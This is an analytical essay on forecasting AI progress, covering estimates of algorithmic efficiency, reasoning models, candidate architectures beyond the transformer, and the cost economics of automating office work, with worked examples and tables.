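Gundlach and colleagues attribute an efficiency gain of about 1,300 times to two changes. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7. All the other inventions they counted add a combined factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which they use because the gains multiply, the two changes make up 88% of the total. Both are scale-dependent, meaning they save proportionally more as training runs get larger.

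A simple formula shows how this can mislead a small test:

gain at compute C = gain at C₀ × (C / C₀)^s.

Here C₀ is the compute of the test and s is how quickly the gain grows with compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the gain of modern transformers over LSTMs grew 63% a year while training compute grew 4.1-fold, which implies that s is about 0.35. If a new architecture with the same s only breaks even in a small experiment at 10¹⁷ FLOP, its gain would be 2.2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 120 at 10²³ FLOP. An architecture that was half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP would still be about 60 times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP, but a laboratory that ran only the small experiment would have rejected it.

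Forecasters should therefore check results at several sizes to see whether the advantage grows. In this example, it would grow almost fivefold between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, which should be visible. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

The study's weak point is that it extrapolates its curves across about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The total has also changed between accounts of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it as 6,930, and Epoch AI gives more than 20,000 at the somewhat larger scale of 10²³ FLOP. The 2026 paper and the current one give the same scale-independent factor of 2.6, which amounts to only about 9% a year.

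LSTMs may also look worse than they are, because hardly anyone has worked out how to train them at large scale, while transformers have had years of tuning. This resembles the hardware lottery, except that the advantage comes from know-how rather than chips. It still seems plausible that transformers gain more from scale, since an earlier study of speech models found the same.

When the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, it is harder to treat those algorithms as a source of progress independent of compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. In that model, capabilities would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

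### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency come from published models rather than experiments. Researchers collect each model's training compute, performance and release date, and calculate how much less compute later models needed to perform equally well. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, which Gundlach and colleagues calculate as roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

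*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a combined score from many benchmarks, which can follow progress for longer than any single test. It assumes that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among models trained with the same recipe, k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The division makes this very sensitive to small errors. If k were 0.12, the same rise in b would imply a gain of 12.

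In experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training text datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better model designs gave 3.7.

| Source | Gain per year | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Public designs and data, small runs, 2019–2025 |
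| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | None for the yearly rate | Extrapolated experiments, measured against an LSTM, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.5–64×, after an update of the data | Published language models, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× | Published models, scores on many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | One researcher's best guess for all training |

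The estimates differ partly because they start from different baselines. Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they leave out the switch to transformers, the largest jump in Gundlach's account. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter using mixture-of-experts models, to which they assign a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers. Successively larger models of this kind improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but don't improve beyond the initial doubling when measured against an ordinary transformer.

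Data explains another part of the difference. Estimates from published models usually count every improvement that extra compute can't explain, including better training text. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents Beren Millidge's argument that calling all of this "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Epoch AI finds his case fairly persuasive. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs aren't very different.

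Patel and Han's result supports him, but only for small models. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also note that much research on model design was meant to keep huge training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The combined gain in their experiment was about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two parts would give.

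Some models also depend on compute that isn't counted as part of their own training. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, all 3 to 4 times a year, agree by coincidence, because two measure training and the third measures the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly through distillation.

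Estimates from published models often assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one such study's estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

Quoting a single range hides much of the disagreement about how quickly training becomes more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. Over five years, a rate of 2 makes training 32 times as efficient, and a rate of 6 makes it nearly 7,800 times as efficient.

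Researchers also disagree about whether to watch for rare breakthroughs or many small steps. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), attributes most of the gains to the accumulation of small changes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of them to one new architecture and one new rule for dividing compute. Their evidence is more direct, but it stops in 2023 and excludes reasoning models.

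### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known examples, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They appear to have used no new architecture, so a forecaster who watched only for a successor to the transformer would have missed them.

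In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear demonstration that reinforcement learning can improve a language model that has already been trained. After DeepSeek applied it to one of its own models, the success rate on a set of difficult school competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the rate to 86.7%.

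That last improvement came entirely from extra compute at inference. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer does about a hundred times as many operations as one that answers directly, with no further training. Training compute alone therefore no longer determines how well a model performs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A forecaster using the old rate would have expected a rise of 16 points over the next two years instead of 30, and would have predicted the 30-point rise nearly two years too late.

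Epoch AI also found that the overall record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two types of model, because laboratories moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models fitted those three measures best, with reasoning models showing a single jump and then improving two to three times as fast.

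The estimated timing of the acceleration doesn't exactly match the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before the release, though growth in METR's time horizons sped up in October. The exact month is uncertain because there are so few leading models, and other improvements may have contributed.

Ranking models by training compute also puts two of OpenAI's models in the wrong order. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier and which GPT-5 clearly outperformed. OpenAI seems to have gained more by applying reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by training another very large one. Training compute therefore failed as a guide just when progress sped up. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because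 reinforcement learning would soon need large amounts of compute too. If so, training compute may become a better guide again.

An early sign came in 2022, when Google researchers found that asking a language model to write out its steps made it much better at mathematics. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and small models often got worse, so this was another gain that an experiment on small models would have missed. A forecaster who took the result seriously would have had more than two years' warning, but nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning could improve the steps so much.

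### Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries

Another approach is to watch for abilities that current systems lack, whatever architecture provides them. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes a method for choosing which abilities to watch for. Experts name the milestones between current systems and some outcome, then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the others it makes more likely. The milestones with many outgoing arrows are the "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) revises the method to also include bottlenecks, which are milestones that must be reached before something important can happen.

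Unlike asking experts for a date, this method shows why they disagree and what would change their minds. Cremer and Whittlestone applied it to AI that matches an average adult in the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, including psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, about the limits of deep learning, and derived 34 milestones from the answers, ranging from grammar to conscious perception. However, they drew the map themselves and called the results preliminary. They identified two canaries in the 2020 version and three in the 2021 version.

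The first was symbol-like representations, which would let a system separate the parts of what it observes and label each one, as algebra uses x for any number. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this would support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Judged by performance, AI has largely passed this sign. Genewein and colleagues' examples from 2026 include the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Both require handling a great many symbols consistently. It is much less clear whether the models represent symbols internally in the separate, tidy form that the experts had in mind. Models also produced good grammar years before anyone had shown that they represent symbols this way.

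The second canary was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, find it when needed and revise it. On the map, arrows led from it to continual learning, coping with changing data, reinterpreting old information, and acting when rewards are delayed. Systems in 2026 have this ability only in part. They can refer to long documents in their context while working, and AI agents can save notes and search them later. But the parameters of a typical deployed model stay fixed, so it doesn't get better at a job through practice as a new employee would. Agents can still finish long programming tasks, which suggests that some abilities on the map didn't require fully flexible memory.

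The third was positing unobservables, which means using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intention. Current models do this routinely in text, for example when they explain characters' motives or suggest hidden causes for a program's failure. But the original description refers to the visual features of scenes, where the evidence is weaker. A model may correctly explain why a hidden object still exists and then fail to keep track of one in a video.

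On this rough count, AI has passed one sign in performance, partly passed another, and passed the third in text but less clearly in vision. The map was less accurate about the order of events. It showed memory as a foundation for much else, but language models became good at analogies and long tasks with improvised forms of memory. The list was still better than a guess, because the experts identified flexible memory and continual learning as problems in 2020 and researchers are still working on both.

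Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a canary is useful only if it appears some time before the abilities that follow it. They also expect the method to work better for narrow, near-term questions. A map for one occupation would be easier to test, because its milestones could be actual tasks.

### Candidates to succeed or extend the transformer

State-space models address the cost of long texts. In one layer of a transformer, attention takes work proportional to n² × d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each one. A recurrent layer takes n × d². Vaswani and colleagues noted that attention is cheaper when n is smaller than d, which was normal for sentences in 2017. Here is how the comparison changes with longer texts:

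| Text | n | d | Attention work (n²d) | Recurrent work (nd²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long sentence | 50 | 512 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 0.1 |
| A long article | 8,192 | 8,192 | 550 billion | 550 billion | 1 |
| A novel | 100,000 | 8,192 | 82 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 12 |
| Several long books | 1,000,000 | 8,192 | 8,200 trillion | 67 trillion | 122 |

The real penalty is smaller, because a transformer layer also does other work that grows only in proportion to n. In a standard design, attention overtakes this other work at about 6 × d tokens, or 49,000 for the larger d in the table. At a million tokens, attention takes about 20 times as much work as everything else in the layer. Storing the numbers for a million earlier tokens also takes about 160 GB of memory, at the rate in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example.

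A state-space model avoids this growth by keeping a summary, or state, of fixed size. Its basic rule is

new state = A × old state + B × new token,

and the model computes its output from the state. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, lets B and the effect of A depend on the token, so the model can learn what to keep and what to forget. Unlike an LSTM, it can process a whole text in parallel during training. The drawback is that a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of an unlimited text.

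Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) tested this with models of 8 billion parameters. Pure Mamba models had trouble with tasks such as looking up a number in a long phone book. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat an ordinary transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted it would generate text up to eight times as fast.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid for one model in 2025, then returned to full attention for the next. It said the hybrid, which needs less compute, had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. In the same month, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported that its own hybrid outperformed full attention in a model with 48 billion parameters.

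If a hybrid keeps full attention in one layer out of four, and the replacement in the other layers needs almost no computation, it would do about 3.5 times less work than an ordinary transformer on a million tokens, but only about 13% less on 10,000 tokens. Hybrids therefore look like a real improvement for long documents and long-running agents, and a minor one for short questions. They are the candidate closest to ordinary use, but they mainly reduce the computation needed for existing abilities.

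The ability to learn after deployment would be a bigger change. The main difficulty is that adjusting a model's parameters to store new information tends to damage the information they already hold. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite new passages as study notes and then train on the notes. It then answered 47% of questions about the passages from memory, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it trained on new ones.

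A model that learned separately for each customer would also be more expensive to run, because customers could no longer share all its parameters and would lose some of the savings from sharing a chip. Storing only a small set of changes for each customer would reduce the extra cost. This kind of learning could have a large effect on automation, because much of an employee's usefulness comes from knowing one particular workplace, but most of the published evidence comes from small models.

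World models predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action. A system with a good world model could test several actions in its predictions and choose the best. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a scene that a user can move around in and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan simple movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories. Both results are impressive over short periods, but neither system yet shows the steady improvement across many tasks and model sizes that supported the case for transformers in 2020.

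### Are language models the path to AGI?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta, has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he puts the information from the eyes at about 2 megabytes a second, which makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

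That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what children learn about the physical world. Most of the visual data is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much a child learns from it. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can learn structure only from data with regular patterns.

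He also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Reasoning models have largely undermined this argument. They often write tens of thousands of tokens and tend to become more accurate when they do, because they can correct their mistakes, which the formula assumes is impossible.

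As an alternative, LeCun proposes a world model that predicts an abstract description of what will happen next and ignores details such as how each leaf on a tree moves. The data argument is a reasonable case for trying this in physical work, but it is less convincing for mathematics and programming, where language models have kept improving.

Sutton doesn't accept his "bitter lesson" as an answer to LeCun, though people often use it that way because language models are simple systems that improved enormously with more computing. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people write, have no real goal, and don't learn from the consequences of their actions. The supply of human text is also limited. He therefore expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

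The usual reply to Sutton is that the two kinds of learning complement each other. Imitating text gives a model enough knowledge to attempt hard problems, and reinforcement learning then lets it learn from success and failure. DeepSeek's experiment supports this, because random attempts by an untrained network would almost never have solved a competition problem. It doesn't answer the whole objection, since the learning still takes place before release and works best where a computer can easily check the answer. Progress on work that lacks such checks, like running a project for a year, would be better evidence against Sutton than another record in mathematics.

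Some of the dispute is about names. Leading systems now take in images, use software tools and train by reinforcement learning, so the term "language model" fits them less and less. Genewein and colleagues treat a change of paradigm as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger versions of current systems, groups of cooperating agents and AI that improves itself. LeCun's alternative keeps part of the current approach, since V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. Even if he is right about what AI should learn to predict, today's chips and the transformer might not become obsolete.

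## When does a technical advance make office work automatable?

A technical advance makes a piece of office work automatable only if AI can then do the task to an acceptable standard and for less than it costs to pay a person. Announcements of new models and chips usually concern whether AI can do the task well enough. Whether it costs less than a person also depends on factors that chips and architectures don't change, such as how many similar tasks a firm has and how much damage a mistake would do.

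### The cost condition

Automating a task saves money when

set-up cost per task + model use + checking + (error rate × cost of an error) < labour cost.

The set-up cost per task is the cost of adapting the system to the firm and connecting it to the firm's records, divided by the number of tasks the system will do. Checking is the time people spend reviewing the output. The last term on the left covers mistakes that get past the check, but it should include only those a human worker would have avoided, since people make mistakes too.

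Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer has 10,000 simple claims to process. Each takes a clerk 20 minutes, which costs $10 at $30 an hour. An AI system costs $20,000 to set up, or $2 per claim, and $0.50 per claim to run. A clerk spends six minutes checking each result, which costs $3. Two percent of the claims still contain an error that costs $100 to fix, which adds an average of $2 per claim. The total is $7.50 per claim, a quarter less than the original $10.

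| Change | Set-up | Model use | Checking | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $7.50 |
| Model price falls tenfold | $2.00 | $0.05 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $7.05 |
| Number of claims falls tenfold | $20.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $25.50 |
| Checking takes one minute | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Each error costs $1,000 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $20.00 | $25.50 |

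A tenfold fall in the model's price saves only 45 cents per claim. An insurer with a tenth as many claims would pay $20 per claim for set-up alone, so it would keep its clerks. The break-even point is about 4,400 claims, and even a free model would lower it only to 4,000. Cheaper computing matters much more when model use is a large part of the cost, such as when an agent uses $30 of computing to do a $50 job.

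The insurer also doesn't get the full saving automatically. A clerk who finishes a claim in six minutes instead of 20 is paid the same per day, so the insurer gains only if it handles more claims, gives its clerks other useful work or employs fewer of them.

### Lists of exposed jobs

Most attempts to infer from the technology which jobs are at risk have looked only at the first threshold. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) divided work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine tasks, whose rules nobody understands well enough to program. Its nonroutine examples included driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque. Autor, Levy and Murnane also thought very few computer technologies could form persuasive arguments.

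This distinction explained the past well. The shift away from routine work in America was small in the 1960s and grew in the 1970s, mainly in industries that were adopting computers quickly. The distinction predicted the future less well because it assumed that people would have to write the rules. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote and said that such software had played little part in the computer revolution so far. That was true in 2003, but neural networks later made the assumption false.

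Ten years later, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that computers could learn almost any task from enough data, except those limited by three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings, including originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They applied the model to 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of US employment was in jobs with a probability of automation above 0.7.

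Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs in the 47% could potentially be automated over "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many actually would be, although people have often repeated the figure as a forecast of job losses. When Frey and Osborne trained their model on half of the labelled occupations, it accurately predicted the labels of the other half. But this only shows that their 70 judgments were consistent with one another. If the group was wrong about creative work in general, the model would have learned the same mistake.

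*The Future of Employment* put the probability of automation at 4% for writers and application developers, 8% for graphic designers, 10% for travel agents and 79% for heavy-truck drivers. But generative AI reached text, images and code first. Frey and Osborne reappraised their forecasts in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that chatbots could now do many things that had required social intelligence, and that image and text generators could recombine existing ideas with great success. They now expected travel agents, telemarketers and call-centre operators to vanish. They still thought that personal relationships, radically original work and unstructured physical work would remain human without major leaps in technology.

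Frey and Osborne also suspected in 2023 that language models of the kind then in use might not get much better. They doubted that training data could grow much further or that companies would keep paying for much more computing. The first reasoning models appeared the following year.

The 2013 list was a poor guide to how exposed programming was, perhaps partly because none of its nine ratings measures how easily someone can check the result. Autor and colleagues had asked whether people could write rules for doing a task. For reinforcement learning, a rule for recognising a correct answer can be enough, and software tests provide one. The 2023 reappraisal comes close to this point when it observes that AI does best where people know what to optimise, such as the score in a video game.

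*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) was much more accurate about the direction of change. It counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it with no loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 both labelled the tasks. About 15% of US work tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and 47 to 56% were exposed to a model plus software that people could build on it. Around 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

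Jobs that use writing and programming skills tended to be highly exposed. Higher-paid jobs were also generally more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found the highest risk in low-paid jobs. According to Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, too, exposure to AI seems concentrated in white-collar jobs, while earlier technologies mostly affected middle- and low-skilled jobs.

"Exposed" here means only that the tools could save a worker time. Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, or predict when firms would adopt the tools. The results also depend heavily on software other than the model. By the human annotators' ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a model's language and coding abilities alone, but up to 49% had at least half exposed when other generative models and software were added.

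All three lists treat the tasks in a job as fixed. Frey and Osborne give the lamplighter as a counterexample. A task-by-task assessment would have found the job safe because nobody had built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts, but electric street lighting made the job unnecessary. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work even though, as Autor and colleagues pointed out, they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

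### When is automation cheaper than a worker?

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), from Neil Thompson's group at MIT, estimated the second threshold for computer vision. They identified 420 tasks that involve looking at something, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate the work had to be, then estimated the cost of a system that accurate.

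The paper's introductory example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. Automating the checks could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. Even in the paper's cheapest scenario, where data and computing are free, the system would cost $165,000 to build and about $123,000 a year to maintain, or roughly $720,000 over five years at the paper's 5% discount rate. If savings include employee benefits as well as wages, a bakery would need about 38 bakers to justify the system, or around 150 at the paper's standard engineering costs.

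Most firms are in the bakery's position. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Firms building their own systems would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that make up only 23% of that pay, or 49% in the cheapest scenario. The share would be 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy.

In the sensitivity tests, changing the price of GPU time from 34 cents an hour to 10 cents or $1 had a fairly small effect, because an hour was already enough to classify about 50 million images. Engineering, data and the required accuracy mattered more, but reducing any single cost did not raise the share above 33%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, accordingly treats customisation for each company as the obstacle, and says that whether it pays depends on the performance the company needs and the scale a supplier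 can reach.

Svanberg and colleagues also compared the exposure lists with the risk of unemployment in different US occupations from 2010 to 2020. Their own two measures explained 10.9% of the variation, while Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained about 0.1%. This is a rough test, because unemployment has many causes and Frey and Osborne allowed up to two decades for their 2013 predictions. Another measure, based on tasks but not on costs, explained 10.7%, so the result is not strong evidence for adding costs.

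The same MIT group has since replaced its all-or-nothing choice with a sliding scale. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a firm can buy a less accurate model and leave the rest of the task to a person. The share of work replaced is

uncertainty the model removes ÷ uncertainty the task requires someone to remove,

up to a maximum of 1. For example, sorting items into eight equally likely categories involves 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no questions settle it. If the job tolerates 0.2 bits of remaining uncertainty and the model leaves 1 bit, it replaces 2 ÷ 2.8, or 71%, of the work.

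The last part of the work tends to be the most expensive to automate. In one comparison, Li and colleagues made the model 20 times larger, trained it for five times as many steps and gave it four times as much data. The share of labour replaced rose only from 80% to 91% on a simple task with two categories, but from 35% to 75% on a task with 500. A firm may therefore do best with a moderately good model, even if a better one could do the whole task.

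Li and colleagues estimate that single firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 10.8% of pay for vision tasks, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. The earlier estimate was 23%, but the method changed, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. If one system served the whole economy, the share would be 99.6%.

They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Their figures support this much better for firms that build separate systems than for the economy-wide case, where 95.8% of the pay goes to tasks worth automating fully and hardly any partial automation remains. Whether people keep part of the work therefore depends largely on whether suppliers can sell the same system to many customers without rebuilding it for each one. Language models are already shared in this way, but a general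 model still has to learn each firm's own records, products and rules.

Neither paper measured whether firms automated the tasks it identified. *AI and Scale* comes closer to a test because it fits a similar model using data on the share of US firms that used computer vision in 2023. It projects that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use computer vision by 2035, assuming that computing costs keep falling as they have. Differences in scale explain about three-quarters of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people, which is consistent with the earlier papers on the importance of scale.

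### Checking and complete office tasks

Office work better shows how much effort it takes to check a model's work. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, published in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals in each field compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the human's in 38.8% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

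OpenAI also estimated what this would save. An expert took almost seven hours on average, at a cost of $361, and reviewing a result took nearly two hours, at $86. GPT-5 itself cost less than a dollar. If someone reviews every result and an expert redoes each one that isn't good enough, the expected cost is

model use + review + (1 − success rate) × cost of the expert.

At GPT-5's success rate, that comes to about $308, a saving of only 15%, though the model alone was hundreds of times cheaper than the expert. If the success rate rose to 83% and the other costs stayed the same, it would be about $148. Even with a model that always succeeded, each task would cost $87, nearly all of it for review. Cheaper computing would then save almost nothing, and to cut costs further the firm would have to find out which results it could safely leave unchecked.

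GDPval probably overstates the models' abilities somewhat, because each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, while real office workers often have to find out what the client wants. Two pieces of work can also tie without either being good enough to use.

### Response delay and telephone service

For some kinds of work, particular technical properties matter more than general ability. In telephone service, one such property is the delay before the system answers. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation. OpenAI's first voice mode used three models in sequence, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In 2024, GPT-4o processed the audio directly in one network and cut the average to 0.32 seconds. It could also respond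 to tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

Progress in AI voice agents was a useful early sign of automation because it removed an obstacle to one fairly well-defined kind of work. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) tested an AI voice agent on about 70,000 people applying for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Either a human or the AI interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 18% more likely to start work, so the agent was evidently good enough for a structured conversation.

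The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a worse experience with a voice bot. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying the bot had reduced the number of calls. The union said that calls were increasing and staff were working overtime. The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised. One bank's mistake is weak evidence about the technology, but the two jobs differ in ways that may explain the different results. An interviewer can follow much the same script every time, and a recruiter sees the result before anyone acts on it, whereas a bank's customers call about all sorts of problems and a wrong answer may cost them money straight away.

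### Usable context and long projects

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, but it may not use all of that text well. A 2025 test called NoLiMa hid a relevant fact in a long text and asked about it in different words, so the model had to understand the connection instead of matching words. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window. A forecaster who treated the larger window as a sign that AI could manage long projects would have been too early.

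Agents now partly avoid this problem by keeping notes and searching files, and METR's time horizons for programming have grown to many hours. Agents have done worse on other long projects. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a person more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the work of Manus, the best agent at the release, on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%.

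These scores come from 2025 systems and shouldn't be used to judge newer agents. The agents often delivered amateurish work, left parts out or produced files that wouldn't open, so poor memory wasn't the main problem. The low scores contrast sharply with GDPval, where models from the same year came close to matching professionals. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to produce several kinds of file that fit together and to check the result as a client would.

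### Automatic checking and code

Programmers have an unusual advantage because a computer can test their code in seconds for almost nothing. These tests make reinforcement learning easier and reduce the checking term in the cost condition. A new way to test answers in another field might therefore be a better sign of automation there than a faster chip. Bookkeeping already has a partial test, since the accounts must balance. In legal work, software can confirm that a cited case exists, but it can't as easily confirm that the case supports the argument.

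Even in programming, tests cover only part of the job. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to use as it was, because of gaps in the documentation, the agent's own tests or the code quality. A benchmark that counted only passed tests would have greatly underestimated the effort needed to check the work.

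METR also ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This result applies to early 2025 and to people working on projects they already knew well. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the estimates suggested a speed-up, but many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR considered the new figures unreliable. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is itself fairly good evidence of adoption.

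Before then, AI adoption had grown faster than measured output. Simone Daniotti and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Science* that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US developers published on GitHub by the end of 2024, and that this had increased developers' output by 3.6%. The two numbers are compatible because writing functions is only part of a programmer's job, and some of the time saved goes into reading what the model wrote.

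### Price per token and price per completed task

The price of using language models has fallen fast. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. These are prices for matching an older model's performance. Customers who want the best available model usually pay more, and the best models also tend to produce more text.

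What matters to a firm is the price of a finished task. If a check reliably catches failures and the system simply tries again, that price is approximately

(tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate.

Here are three invented systems doing the same task, with a $3 check after each attempt:

| System | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Model cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
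|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20,000 | $10 | $0.20 | 40% | $8.00 |
| New reasoning model | 200,000 | $2 | $0.40 | 80% | $4.25 |
| New small model | 20,000 | $1 | $0.02 | 20% | $15.10 |

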